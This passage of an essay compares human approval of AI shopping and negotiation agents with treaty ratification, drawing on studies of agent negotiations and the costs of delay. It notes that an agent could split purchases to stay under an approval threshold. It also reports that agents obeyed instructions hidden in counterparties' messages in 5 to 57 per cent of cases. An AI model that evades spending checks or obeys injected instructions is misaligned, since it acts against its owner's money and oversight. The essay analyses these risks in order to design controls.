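Besides price, Wang's rules can refer a deal to the owner because it involves a first payment or an unfamiliar recipient, and the owner has to confirm a higher spending limit with a fingerprint or face scan. A program can catch some errors without human review. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between buying and selling agents without human approval. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of cases, compared with 0.6 per cent for mid-range models and none for the strongest. A program can calculate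 the profit on such a contract and reject it before a manager sees it.

An agent can stay under a $400 threshold by making several purchases of $390, so the owner also needs a limit on total spending. Even then, Wang concedes, a compromised agent could spend a day's budget within seconds. Wang's protocol also allows any payment that satisfies at least one of the owner's policies, so a single loose policy can let through payments that stricter ones would block.

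### Where the analogy with treaties fails

Ratification gave governments time to read what an envoy had signed far away. Two agents can finish bargaining in seconds, so almost all the delay in a two-stage purchase comes from the person reviewing it. Waiting can be expensive when prices move or the other side is also dealing with competitors. In the trials by Liang and Xu, agents took about three rounds to agree, where theory predicted little more than one. Assuming each extra round was costly, the researchers found that the delay destroyed between 21 and 34 per cent of the possible gains, not counting any delay from human review.

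AI agents also negotiate far more often than governments do. Governments took almost fifty years to sign the roughly 2,600 investment treaties that Haftel and Thompson studied. One recent competition between AI agents, which Liang and Xu cite, produced 182,812 negotiations. Legislatures can give a treaty weeks of committee hearings because they receive so few. A company whose agents bargain with thousands of suppliers has to make most of its decisions in advance, as general rules, and its managers can consider only the exceptions individually.

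A ruler also had some reason to trust his envoy, who risked his career and sometimes, like the Dutch deputies of 1668, his life. An AI agent has no comparable stake. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that the law does not generally hold the agent itself responsible for a broken contract, and that the agent would have no reason to care if it did. The other side can also turn an agent in the middle of a conversation, without the bribe an ambassador would have required. In Liu's tests, agents that received instructions hidden in the other side's messages obeyed them in 5 to 57 per cent of cases.

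Reputation also restrains principals less than it restrains states. There are fewer than 200 states, and they remember which governments fail to ratify. If Ana refuses ten phones in a week, the eleventh seller probably won't know. A marketplace could publish how often each buyer refuses deals that an agent has accepted, but a buyer with a bad record might open a new account.
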